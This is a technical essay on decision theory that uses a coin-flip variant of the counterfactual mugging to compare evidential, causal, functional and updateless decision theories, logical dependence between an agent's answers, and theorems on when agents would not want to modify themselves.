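In the refined version you pay $1 to avoid $1 million of damage, so (2a − 1)(p − q) only has to be above one in a million for paying to be the better choice. The table shows how large p − q must be to meet this condition.

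| Omega's accuracy | Original game | Refined version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 0.01 | above 0.000001 |
| 90% | above 0.0125 | above 0.00000125 |
| 60% | above 0.05 | above 0.000005 |
| 51% | above 0.5 | above 0.00005 |

These thresholds are low, but not everyone will meet them. If you decide on a whim, your payment is no evidence of what you would have done after tails, so p equals q and you should refuse. If you think heads is lucky and tend to pay only after heads, p may even be lower than q. But if you are sure that you would do the same after either result, p is 1 and q is 0, and with a perfect predictor you can expect $9,900 from paying and nothing from refusing.

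The usual causal objection is that paying would only be good news about a prediction you cannot change. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sharpens the objection. Newcomb's predictor threatens to show you what is in the closed box unless you pay £100,000. Under EDT you should pay to stay ignorant, because once you knew the contents you would take both boxes, which is strong evidence that the closed box is empty.

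The coin game has the same feature. Suppose that, after either result, someone will read you Omega's prediction before you answer unless you bribe them. Once you know the prediction, your answer gives you no further evidence about it, so you would refuse to pay the $100. The tails-self would do the same, so you should expect to hear that Omega predicted refusal. If you are sure that both selves would pay without hearing the prediction, you should be willing to pay almost $9,900 not to hear it. A defender of EDT can say that people who hear it really do leave with less. Even so, recommending that people pay thousands of dollars to avoid free, accurate information is a real weakness of the theory.

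### If you already know your own inclinations

A different objection is that you may know yourself too well for your answer to give you new evidence. It comes from an argument philosophers originally used to defend EDT. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, much like Nozick's story of the son and the deadly gene, smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smokers have an 80% chance of cancer and non-smokers 20%. If smoking is worth 1 point and cancer is worth −10, the evidential value of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2. Under EDT, it seems you should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that you are likely to get cancer.

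According to the tickle defence, you can feel the desire to smoke (the "tickle") before you act on it. Once you have noticed the desire, smoking gives you no further evidence that you will get cancer. Your probability of cancer is then the same whether you smoke or not, so under EDT you may smoke.

In the coin game, the same reasoning can remove the evidential case for paying. Suppose half of all people are generous and pay 90% of the time, and the other half are cautious and pay 10% of the time. Within each type, a person's answers to heads and tails are independent. If you don't know your type, paying is evidence that you are generous, so p = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and q = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With a perfect predictor, paying is then better by $6,300. Once you know your type, paying is no evidence of how you would answer on the other side of the coin, and the evidential case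 disappears.

But suppose you can tell by looking inward that you are generous. The probability that you would have paid after tails is then 90% whether or not you pay now, so you can expect $8,900 from paying and $9,000 from refusing. If you can tell that you are cautious, the figures are $900 and $1,000. Either way, you should refuse under EDT, just as under CDT.

One commenter on *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* said that your way of deciding causes both Omega's prediction and your choice. That alone does not answer the objection, since smoking and cancer also have a common cause in Schwarz's example. But you can detect a desire before you choose, whereas you don't know where your reasoning will lead until you finish it. If you would have reasoned the same way after tails, you learn something from your answer after heads that you could not have learned by examining your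 inclinations.

The objection works only if you know your inclinations well but are still unsure what you will do. If you are already certain that your reasoning will lead you to refuse, the probability of paying is zero, and calculating probabilities conditional on paying would mean dividing by zero. The value of paying is then undefined in EDT, so you can't use EDT to show that refusing is better.

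Suppose you know that you are generous, and that in a fraction k of cases the same reasoning settles both answers, so they must agree. In the rest, the answers are independent, as before. Then p is k + 0.9(1 − k) and q is 0.9(1 − k), so p − q is k. With a perfect predictor, you should pay in the original game if k is above 1%, and in the refined version if k is above one in a million. If your occasional refusals come entirely from passing moods that would not have carried over to the other result, k is zero and the objection succeeds.

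## Logical dependence between answers to different inputs

The evidential reason to pay Omega is strongest when the same reasoning would determine your answer after either heads or tails. Functional decision theory (FDT) offers another reason to pay in such cases. Unlike the simulation argument, it doesn't require you to doubt that the coin landed heads. It relies on a link called logical dependence, which is easiest to see in a pair of calculators.

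### Two calculators and one sum

Suppose you type 6288 + 1048 into a calculator and it shows 7336. You can be almost certain that a working calculator on the other side of the world will show 7336 for the same sum, even if it has a different design. Logical dependence is this kind of link between two events, where both reflect the output of the same computation and neither causes the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use this example to introduce "subjunctive dependence", which also includes ordinary cause and effect but excludes coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. They also doubt that a shared cause always explains why calculators agree, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately and build calculators that give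 the same answers.

Under FDT, you choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An exact twin in the prisoner's dilemma runs your procedure on the same input, so you compare a world where you both cooperate with one where you both defect, and you cooperate. A good predictor has an accurate model of your procedure, so you also take one box in Newcomb's problem.

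EDT agrees with FDT in both cases, but the two theories differ over correlations that don't come from your reasoning. In the example where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, the gene neither runs nor predicts your decision procedure. An FDT agent therefore assigns the same chance of cancer whether it smokes or not, so it smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

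P stands for your probabilities, x for what you have observed and V for the value of the outcome. G is a graph showing what depends on what. The "do" means that you set a variable directly and then change only what depends on it. CDT has a similar formula, but there you set your physical act and follow its causal effects, whereas under FDT you set the output of the procedure.

### When the inputs differ

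A function cannot return two different outputs for the same input, so an exact twin must do as you do. But the heads-self and the tails-self receive different inputs, so a procedure can return "pay" for heads and "refuse" for tails without contradiction. This leaves open whether choosing after heads settles the choice after tails.

Two different inputs may or may not produce the same answer. 6288 + 1048 and 1048 + 6288 both equal 7336, because order makes no difference in addition. Order does matter in subtraction, so 6288 − 1048 is 5240 and 1048 − 6288 is −5240. Whether the answers to two inputs match depends on what the procedure does with the difference between the inputs.

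The formula for FDT leaves open whether your answers to different inputs depend on each other. Because the observation x is part of the variable's name, your answer to heads and your answer to tails are separate variables. Yudkowsky and Soares use two such variables in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where you see whether the million is there before you choose. An agent who sees a full box varies its answer to "full" and holds fixed the probability of what it would do if it saw an empty box. That probability makes little difference there, but in the coin game your answer to the other input determines whether you get the $10,000.

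FDT agents, as Yudkowsky and Soares define them, would pay Omega even if the two answers were independent. After hearing heads, they still count the $10,000 that their willingness to pay after heads would have earned them after tails, so paying is still worth $4,950 on average, as it was before the flip. But once you have heard heads, you know that you won't receive that particular $10,000. Someone who treats the coin's result as settled can therefore accept everything about the calculators and still reject this reason to pay. For them, paying makes sense only if their answer to heads is linked to their answer to tails.

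### Two procedures

Here are two ways of deciding whether to pay:

| Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the rules and ignore the coin. | 1. Read the coin. |
| 2. Work out whether to pay in a game with these rules. | 2. After heads, return the answer stored under "heads". |
| 3. Return the result. | 3. After tails, return the answer stored under "tails". |

If you use procedure A, you and Omega are like the two calculators. You run the calculation in step 2 after hearing heads, and Omega runs the same calculation to predict what you would do after tails. If the result is to pay, you receive $9,900, and if the result is to refuse, you receive nothing. You therefore have a reason to pay even if you accept that the coin landed heads and care only about your own money.

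If you use procedure B, changing the answer under "heads" doesn't change the answer under "tails", so you should refuse, for the same reason as under CDT.

Suppose that procedure A leads to paying, and that both stored answers in procedure B are also "pay". The two procedures then give the same output for every input, so Omega gives both agents $10,000. But logical dependence gives only the user of A a reason to pay. The link between the answers therefore depends on how a procedure produces them, which Omega doesn't need to know.

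This makes an objection in the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) especially awkward. He argues that there is no real fact about which algorithm a physical process carries out. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether someone's brain follows A or B.

You could instead ask whether an argument against paying that would change your mind after heads would also change it after tails. If the same considerations would change both answers, you are more like A than B. You can find this out about a person without naming their algorithm. The result would usually be a matter of degree, whereas the two calculators either compute the same sum or don't.

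### The colour of the walls

In the 2019 post that introduced the game, Leong treated the player as using procedure B. Leong argued that because the tails-self sees something different, its choice is not logically tied to yours. You have a selfish reason to cooperate with a clone, but nothing you do can persuade a selfish tails-self to cooperate. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts.

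A commenter saw no need for this change, because your behaviour after heads is closely correlated with your behaviour after tails, which Omega has predicted. By paying, you "logically cause" Omega to give you $10,000, just as one-boxers get Omega to fill the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. On this view, you can keep evaluating acts if you have a good theory of which acts are correlated, and you needn't care about the tails-self.

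Leong replied that when you imagine your options, you should keep the coin on heads but treat your answer to tails as independent. Leong's reason was that you can't compare options without leaving out some of what you know about yourself. If you know that you always choose the best option, only one choice is possible, and you have nothing to compare it with. Leong would therefore erase your knowledge of how you decide, so that you can imagine paying after heads and refusing after tails.

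This goes further than it needs to. To compare paying with refusing, you have to set aside any knowledge of which answer you will give, but you can still know that you would give the same answer after either result. Someone using procedure A is in this position before finishing the calculation.

The commenter then offered an analogy in which two copies play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, one with green walls and the other with blue. The wall color distinguishes the copies, but you would still expect them to make the same choice. The coin's result likewise distinguishes you from your counterfactual self without influencing the decision.

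The analogy works only if the colour doesn't affect the procedure's choice. The forum post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes a game in which two copies each choose heads or tails and win only if their choices differ. Exact copies in identical surroundings always make the same choice, so they lose. A commenter suggested letting the players see their numbers, so that player 1 could choose one side and player 2 the other. Green and blue walls would also let them choose differently. The post's author replied that twins who can see their numbers need not make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma either.

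In the coin game, the heads-self would do best if it refused and the tails-self would have paid. But any good reason for the heads-self to refuse applies equally to the tails-self, and if both act on it, both get nothing. You could avoid this with an arbitrary rule, such as refusing only after the result that comes first in the alphabet. People do use such rules to break ties, so the commenter was wrong if they meant that the coin could never matter. For someone with no such rule, a fair coin is much like the paint. But if the coin is heavily biased, the best policy on average can be to pay after one result and refuse after the other, so someone planning ahead would have a reason to take the result into account.

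### Asking the tails-self for $200

An agent may well know that it would answer the same way after either result without yet knowing what that answer will be. Leong conceded the main point, that for such an agent Omega's prediction depends on what the agent does now, and paying brings the reward.

Leong then proposed a repair. Omega still asks for $100 after heads, but asks for $200 after tails. A consistent person who pays $100 would not automatically pay $200 as well, so Leong suspected that the player would have to consider whole strategies after all. These are the payoffs:

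| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | $9,900 | $9,800 | $9,850 |
| Pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$200 | $4,900 |
| Refuse after either result | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each self still faces a prisoner's dilemma, and always paying is still the best policy on average. Procedure A can take the new price into account and still give the same answer both times, because $100 and $200 are both small compared with $10,000.

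The different prices could matter to someone with a spending limit. Suppose you pay whenever Omega asks for no more than your limit, but you learn your limit only by deciding whether to pay. You think there is a 20% chance that it is below $100, a 10% chance that it is at least $100 but below $200, and a 70% chance that it is $200 or more.

If you pay $100 after heads, the chance that you would have paid $200 after tails is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. If you refuse to pay $100 after heads, you would certainly have refused to pay $200 after tails. If you pay $200 after tails, you would certainly have paid $100 after heads. If you refuse to pay $200 after tails, the chance that you would have paid $100 after heads is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%.

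Your answer therefore changes the probability that your other self would pay by 87.5 percentage points after heads and by about 67 after tails. With a perfect predictor, EDT requires a difference of 1 point to justify paying $100 and 2 points to justify paying $200. So the repair weakens the link between the two answers but leaves it far stronger than EDT requires to justify paying.

Under FDT, the result depends on what you imagine changing. If you imagine a different spending limit, your answers to the requests for $100 and $200 may both change. If you imagine only a different answer to the $100 request, your limit and your answer to the $200 request stay the same.

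If Omega asked for more than $10,000 after tails, a sensible agent would have a reason to treat the two results differently, because paying only after heads would be better on average than always paying. But the tails-self would then lose money even if both selves paid, so it would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Leong's repair therefore has to keep the tails price below $10,000, and in that range always paying is still the best policy.

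Leong admitted that the original argument needed a separate principle to make the two answers independent, and had not yet worked out how to defend one.

### Changing an act, a rule or a program

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a more precise way to describe what you imagine changing. In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised causal graph adds, for each ordinary variable, a second variable that sets how the first responds to its causes. For a decision, the second variable is the decision rule, which gives an act for each observation the agent might make.

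In their version of the twin dilemma, you and your opponent are programs with identical source code. A compiler turns that code into a decision rule for each of you. You can imagine changing your own rule in two ways:

- On the physical reading, you change the result of compiling your copy of the code. Your twin's rule stays the same, so you should defect.
- On the logical reading, you change how that code compiles in every case. Your twin's rule changes with yours, so you should cooperate.

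In the coin game, Omega's prediction depends directly on your decision rule, and there is no twin. Changing the whole rule changes the prediction on either reading. But if you change only the entry for heads, neither reading determines what happens to the entry for tails. The logical reading links all copies of a program, but the central question is about two entries in a single rule.

MacDermott and colleagues also sort decision theories by whether the agent updates on what it observes. In the usual form of FDT, the agent does not update. They describe an "updateful" version, which they had not seen in earlier work, in which the agent takes its observation as given but still counts the logical effects of its act. This agent cooperates with its twin but takes both boxes when it can see the million. You would need this theory if you accept that the coin landed heads and want to pay because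 of logical dependence alone.

To build a graph for this version, MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow between the rule and the act, so that your choice of act affects your rule. In the coin game, however, the act alone doesn't determine the rule. Paying after heads is compatible with "always pay" and "pay after heads only", and refusing is compatible with "never pay" and "pay after tails only". If the graph links paying to "always pay" and refusing to "never pay", you expect $9,900 from paying and nothing from refusing. If your choice doesn't change what you would do after tails, you should refuse. Whoever builds the graph therefore has to specify how your act after heads affects what you would do after tails before using the graph to choose an act.

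It is unclear how anyone could discover the right graph. A randomised trial could in principle measure the causal effects of an act, by assigning acts to similar agents and recording what they receive. MacDermott and colleagues know of no comparable way to find out what would happen if a program compiled differently everywhere, and call this FDT's "epistemic problem". Yudkowsky and Soares agree that working out the structure of logical dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

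### Agents who are only similar

Twins with identical code are an easy case of logical dependence. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe how an FDT agent imagines all instances of its decision function varying together. They also apply this reasoning to an opponent running a close approximation of the agent's algorithm. The 2022 forum post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* disputes that extension.

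Real agents can't carry out FDT perfectly, so they use shortcuts such as random sampling and rules of thumb. Two agents will probably use slightly different shortcuts, which makes them different programs. "Your program returns 'cooperate'" and "my program returns 'cooperate'" are then separate mathematical statements. If I imagine changing my program's output, yours stays the same, so I do better by defecting whatever you do. You reason the same way, and we both defect. On this account, agents who are 99% alike don't have 99% of the logical dependence that exact twins have.

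The heads-self and the tails-self avoid part of this problem because they are the same person, with the same shortcuts. But if you decide partly by random sampling, hearing "tails" instead of "heads" might lead you to reason differently. The post also points out that even two perfect FDT agents may have trouble in a game whose players are in different situations. If each considers only the acts available in its own situation, neither determines the other's answer. This difficulty applies to the coin game, where the two selves see different results.

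However, you may not need to be sure of the link. As under EDT, even a small chance that the same computation determines both your answers is enough to justify paying. The post rejects this defence for separately designed agents, because a theory can be approximated in so many ways that two agents are very unlikely to choose the same one. This is much less of a problem for one person responding to "heads" or "tails".

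The post's own remedy is to use conditional probabilities. You ask how likely the other agent is to cooperate *given* that you do, instead of setting the output of your program. Agents who are similar enough can then cooperate without being identical. In the coin game, this brings back the evidential reason to pay, along with its threshold and the objection that people should not have to pay to avoid information.

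A defender of FDT replied that the post takes the rules for logical variables too seriously. They argued that these variables are practical tools for predicting what happens when an agent decides, and that different agents may draw them differently. You could then use one variable for both of your answers, and FDT would favour paying, but a critic could use two and conclude that you should refuse. Without a standard for choosing between the models, you have to decide whether the answers are linked before you can use FDT.

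### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

jessicata's claim that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist reflects a deeper problem. If your procedure is a fixed mathematical function that returns "refuse" for heads, it could not have returned "pay", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. Philosophers call the supposition that it returned "pay" a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists this among the theory's chief challenges.

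In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, explains why it is difficult to reason from an impossible supposition. Mathematicians make such suppositions, for example when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. In these proofs they accept anything that follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if you paid after heads, it follows both that you would have paid after tails and that you would have refused. Schwarz adds that your probabilities might become incoherent, because you would be supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out while remaining certain of that arithmetic.

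Schwarz then asks whether you can suppose that FDT gives a different output for one problem while holding fixed its output for another. If you can, paying after heads in the coin game does nothing to bring you the $10,000. If you can't, an FDT agent will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem, which Schwarz presents as a worry about FDT. This is less strange in the coin game, where the other problem is the same game with the other side of the coin showing, and Omega has made your reward depend on what you would do there.

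Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. An FDT agent needs to know only how a prediction would change if its own answer were different, which people are fairly good at judging. It doesn't need a complete theory of impossible suppositions.

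The comparison with mathematicians suits an agent who is still deciding, because the agent doesn't yet know which of its suppositions is false. But the comparison doesn't help explain the link between the agent's answers to heads and tails, because an agent can be unsure of both answers without knowing whether one depends on the other.

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask what would happen if you used a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because Omega predicts the function you really use. You would have to imagine Omega predicting that function as though it behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

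Schwarz asks why they don't instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in the present problem. This is possible, since some agents do choose that act. But in the coin game, some agents who pay after heads would also pay after tails and others wouldn't, so you would still have to decide which kind to imagine.

### Acting on the link

Even a well-defined link might be a poor reason to act. In one of Schwarz's examples, having a child would make you miserable, and you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. So under FDT you should have the child. A follower of CDT in the same position stays childless and has a much better life.

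One reader objected that the story is inconsistent, because if your father's choice had to match yours, his father's had to match his, and so on back through the generations, with no explanation of how the line began. The reader added that FDT agents do worse only in situations that perfect links make impossible, apart from cases where someone sets out to punish them for following FDT. Schwarz replied that the links in the examples were meant to be reliable but not perfect, so such situations could arise. In the case of the child, Schwarz saw no sense in which FDT agents do better even on average.

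The coin game is a better case for FDT than the choice of whether to have a child. The person making that choice accepts a miserable life to secure their own existence, though they already know that they exist. In the coin game, after heads, you don't know whether Omega predicted that you would pay after tails, so you don't know whether you will get the $10,000.

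## Choosing an act or choosing a policy

In 2019, Leong concluded from the coin game that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts. Leong considered evaluating individual acts except in problems like the prisoner's dilemma, but rejected this as an unprincipled workaround.

This conclusion involves two changes to the agent. Leong's policy-chooser considers an answer for each side of the coin and weighs those answers by the probabilities it held before the coin landed. Either change is possible without the other. An agent can choose a whole policy even after hearing "heads" and ruling out tails, or choose only what to do after heads without having ruled out tails.

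### Two versions of updateless decision theory

One version of updateless decision theory chooses acts, and another chooses policies. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, puts you in the place of a computer program that receives an input, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. The program finds every place in the world where it or an equivalent program runs on that input. It then works out the consequences of each output and picks the one with the best expected result.

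In the coin game, a program that receives "heads" does not rule out that the coin landed tails and Omega is working out what the program would do after heads. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 on average, the same as before the flip.

An agent that chooses a policy still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw it gives a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores more for accurate probabilities. The best policy over all possible orders of draws is to give the proportion of red among the balls that remain. After one red ball is drawn, that proportion is 4/9, the same answer you would get by updating.

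Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write this rule, UDT 1.0, as a formula:

π*(o) = the act a with the highest E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

Here o is the observation, π* is the agent's policy, u is the value of the outcome, and p is the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. The agent evaluates an action a by the value it would expect, under p, if it responded to o with a. It uses the observation only to identify which of its policy's responses it is choosing.

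UDT 1.1 chooses all the answers together:

π* = the policy π with the highest E_p(u | π* = π)

Dai introduced this version in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Dai had often described UDT as finding the best function from inputs to outputs, but under the original definition the program only looked for the best output for the input it had received. Dai had assumed that these would give the same result, because UDT accounts for logical correlations between the places where the program runs, but then found an apparent counterexample. Dai quotes the 2010 post's account of this bug in a comment on Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024).

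*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes UDT 1.1 in two steps. The algorithm first computes the expected value of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. This step needs no input. When an input arrives, the algorithm returns the output that the chosen mapping assigns to it.

### The coin game without updating

Let h be 1 if you would pay after heads and 0 if you would refuse, and let t be the same for tails. You receive −100h + 10,000t dollars if the coin lands heads, and −100t + 10,000h if it lands tails. With a fair coin, your average before the flip is

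½(−100h + 10,000t) + ½(−100t + 10,000h) = 4,950h + 4,950t

Under UDT 1.1 you choose h and t together to maximise the whole expression, so you pay after both results. Under UDT 1.0 you choose only h after heads and only t after tails. But paying after heads adds $4,950 to the average whether t is 0 or 1, and paying after tails adds the same amount whether h is 0 or 1. So as long as you don't update on the coin's result, you can choose one act at a time and still pay after both results, receiving $9,900 however the coin lands.

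*UDT1.01* treats the versions of you in different situations as players in one large game. If they update, each cares only about its own branch, so their aims differ, but without updating they all want the same thing. In the coin game, updating gives the heads-self and the tails-self the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If they don't update, both want to maximize the average payoff, which is $9,900 if both would pay, $4,950 if only one would, and nothing if neither would. Paying then dominates refusing, so they no longer face a dilemma.

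The two versions of UDT still agree when the details of the game change. If the chance of heads is c, paying after heads adds 10,000 − 10,100c dollars to your average payoff, and paying after tails adds 10,100c − 100. When c is above the 99.01% threshold, the first amount is negative, so both versions tell you to refuse after heads and pay after tails. If the coin is fair and Omega asks for $200 after tails, as in Leong's repair, the two amounts are $4,950 and $4,900. A less reliable Omega makes both amounts smaller, but neither depends on what you would do after the other result.

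One complication is that UDT 1.0's formula uses conditional expectations, so your answer to heads may be evidence about your answer to tails. If p and q are again the probabilities that the tails-self would pay given that you pay and given that you refuse, the advantage of paying is

4,950(1 + p − q)

Under EDT, if you have updated on heads, you should pay only if p − q is above 0.01. Under UDT 1.0, p − q only has to be above −1, so you should pay unless you are certain that exactly one of your two selves would pay, in which case paying and refusing are equally good. UDT 1.0 therefore gives you a reason to pay even if you look up a separate stored answer for each side of the coin. But as with FDT, this means counting $10,000 that you know you won't receive.

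### Updating first and then choosing a policy

Now suppose you hear "heads", rule out tails, and only then choose a policy. You maximise −100h + 10,000t, so you choose to refuse after heads and pay after tails, expecting to get $10,000. If you had heard "tails", you would have maximised −100t + 10,000h and chosen the reverse. Either way, you refuse to pay for the result you hear, and Omega predicts this, so you get nothing.

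The mistake is to assume that the policy you choose after heads determines what you would have done after tails. Choosing "pay after tails" costs you nothing after heads, because you never have to carry it out. But if the coin had landed tails, you would have chosen again and refused. Omega predicts what the tails-self would do, which may differ from what the heads-self would like it to do.

| | Chooses an act | Chooses a policy |
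|---|---|---|
| Updates on the coin | Refuses and gets $0 | Refuses and gets $0 |
| Doesn't update | Pays and gets $9,900 (UDT 1.0) | Pays and gets $9,900 (UDT 1.1) |

The table applies to an agent who treats its two answers as independent, as Leong did. An agent who updates may still pay if it thinks the answers are linked. Without a link, the difference comes entirely from updating, and Leong was wrong to attribute it to policies. Leong came close to this point in 2019, observing that if you wait to see the coin before deciding, your decision comes too late to affect the prediction, and that evaluating policies therefore suggests an updateless view.

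### Can you choose the policy that gets $10,000?

Michele Campolo was the reader who asked Leong about collecting the full $10,000. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* (Campolo, 2020) describes a conflict in the counterfactual mugging between what looks best before you know the result and what looks best afterwards. In the comments, Campolo extends this conflict to the coin game.

Leong objected that refusing after heads and paying after tails works only half the time. Campolo replied that Leong was assuming an agent must fix its policy at the start and keep to it. According to Campolo, Omega would recognise the intention of someone who adopted the mixed policy after hearing "heads", and would give them the $10,000.

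Campolo is right that someone could have this policy. A person with a lifelong habit of refusing after heads and paying after tails would collect $10,000 after heads, and Omega would have predicted correctly. But you can't acquire the policy by hearing "heads", because Omega has already predicted what you would do if you heard "tails". In that case, you would never form the intention Campolo describes. If you decided the same way, you would instead intend to refuse after tails and to be someone who would have paid after heads. Campolo's proposal fails because, in the description of the game that Campolo quoted, Omega predicts what you would do if you were *told* the other result.

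Leong's other reply is that someone who updates on the result after heads would do the same after tails. This is fair for anyone who has one way of deciding, but it is hard to reconcile with Leong's claim that your answer after tails isn't linked to your answer after heads. If the two answers were fully independent, you might update after heads and not after tails. To rule this out, Leong needs a link between them, and a strong enough link is already a reason to pay, whether you choose acts or policies.

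Campolo also asks why choosing a policy isn't just another act. If we choose policies as well as acts, he asks, why not also choose the code that chooses the policy? In the coin game, choosing a policy after hearing "heads" is just another act by the heads-self, and it has no more influence on the tails-self than refusing does. McAllister's two steps avoid this because the choice of policy doesn't depend on the input, so the heads-self and the tails-self do the same calculation and arrive at the same policy. Adding more levels would make no difference if the calculation at the top still started from "the coin landed heads".

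### When one act at a time is not enough

Policies do matter when the value of one answer depends on another. Demski and colleagues illustrate the bug in UDT 1.0 with an example. You ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask it to choose again. The agent, which knows the payoffs throughout, gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise.

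Under UDT 1.1 the agent compares all four policies and presses green twice. Under UDT 1.0 it considers one press at a time, so it has to estimate how likely the other press is to be green. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the other press is red, whatever it does now. Green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. If it reasons the same way on the other occasion, it gets $5 instead of the $10 it would have got by pressing green twice, and changing only one press would not have helped. Green is the better choice only if the agent thinks the other press has more than a one-third chance of being green.

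The agent has this problem only because you tell it which press it is making. If the two occasions looked the same, it would choose one answer for both, and under UDT 1.0 it would press green every time.

If a and b are 1 for green and 0 for red, the agent receives 5 − 5a − 5b + 15ab dollars. The 15ab term makes the value of pressing green depend on the other press. The average in the coin game, 4,950h + 4,950t, has no term combining h and t, so choosing the best act separately in each case gives the best policy.

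That calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable, however. Suppose that losing $100 would get you evicted, which is as bad for you as losing $20,000, while you value gains at their face value. If you would pay on only one side of the coin, you have an even chance of gaining $10,000 and of being homeless, which is worth −$5,000 on average. Your average before the flip is now

−5,000h − 5,000t + 19,900ht

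Paying after heads improves your prospects if you expect that you would pay after tails, and worsens them if you expect that you would refuse. If your two answers are independent, UDT 1.0 recommends paying only if you think there is more than about a 25% chance that you would pay on the other side. UDT 1.1 recommends paying whatever that chance is, because someone who always pays is sure of $9,900. Leong's advice to judge the policy as a whole is useful to a player this poor, but only when combined with not updating.

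Choosing whole policies quickly becomes impractical. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that repeatedly makes an observation and then acts. With two possible observations and two possible acts at each of ten steps, the agent has 1,023 situations to plan for and 2^1,023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. Under UDT 1.0, the agent compares two acts when a situation arises, although the value of either may be hard to work out.

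### When an agent has no wish to change itself

You can also deal with a later self who would choose badly by binding yourself to a policy. If you follow CDT, you would bind yourself to pay before Omega makes its prediction. Someone who updates and then chooses a policy would do the same, because they can foresee that they will otherwise get nothing. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which a UDT agent would not want to bind itself. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to change it, by analogy with a pattern that repeats across a floor.

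In the model, some acts are self-modifying, meaning they set how the agent will respond to other observations. Each of these acts has a counterpart that looks the same but doesn't modify the agent, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. The agent's effective policy is how it behaves after all its self-modifications take effect.

The theorem about UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, "policy fairness", which says that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Under this assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that includes self-modification, an equally good policy leads to the same behaviour without it. In the coin game, swearing an oath to pay after tails is worth exactly as much as being someone who would pay after tails without the oath, and the agent has already considered the policy of paying without one.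 Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, since the environment could otherwise punish agents simply for not modifying themselves.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every choice in advance. A realistic agent has to think again when it meets a new situation, so it needs a reason to trust a later self whose choices it can't yet predict.

A UDT 1.0 agent leaves its later choices open, but it may still want to modify itself. In the button game, an agent that expects to press red would accept a device that made its other press green, so that it could press green now and collect $10. The second theorem excludes such cases by adding an assumption of "policy coordination". Whenever a policy does at least as well overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own act in the same situation. Under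 this assumption and policy fairness, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. The original coin game meets the condition, because no other policy does as well as always paying. But the assumption is close to the conclusion, since the agent trusts itself largely because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions.

A third theorem gives a UDT 1.0 agent better grounds for trusting itself, at the price of five assumptions:

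- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, without necessarily knowing which acts this will lead to.
- A self-modifying act changes only one response, to some other observation, and can't trigger further modifications.
- A self-modifying act is worth the same as its lookalike would be if the agent were already going to give the response that the modification forces.
- The agent expects that the response it would choose by considering one observation alone is also the best when it considers that observation together with another.
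- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a response to the best joint choice, without knowing what that choice is, as by naming the best response itself. The paper calls this "faith in joint argmax".

The proof compares forcing a response with not forcing one. Forcing a response can't be worth more than having the best possible response. By the faith assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well if the best joint choice determines its response. By the coordination assumption, the agent would choose that response under UDT 1.0. It knows it will follow UDT 1.0 anyway, so it gains nothing by forcing the response.

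An alternative theorem in the appendix assumes that learning one of your other responses would never change which response is best here. The assumption holds in the original coin game, where paying adds the same amount whatever your other self would do, but it fails for the two buttons.

The faith assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which can lead to paradoxes of self-reference. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens the assumption by allowing a gap that disappears on average as the agent learns.

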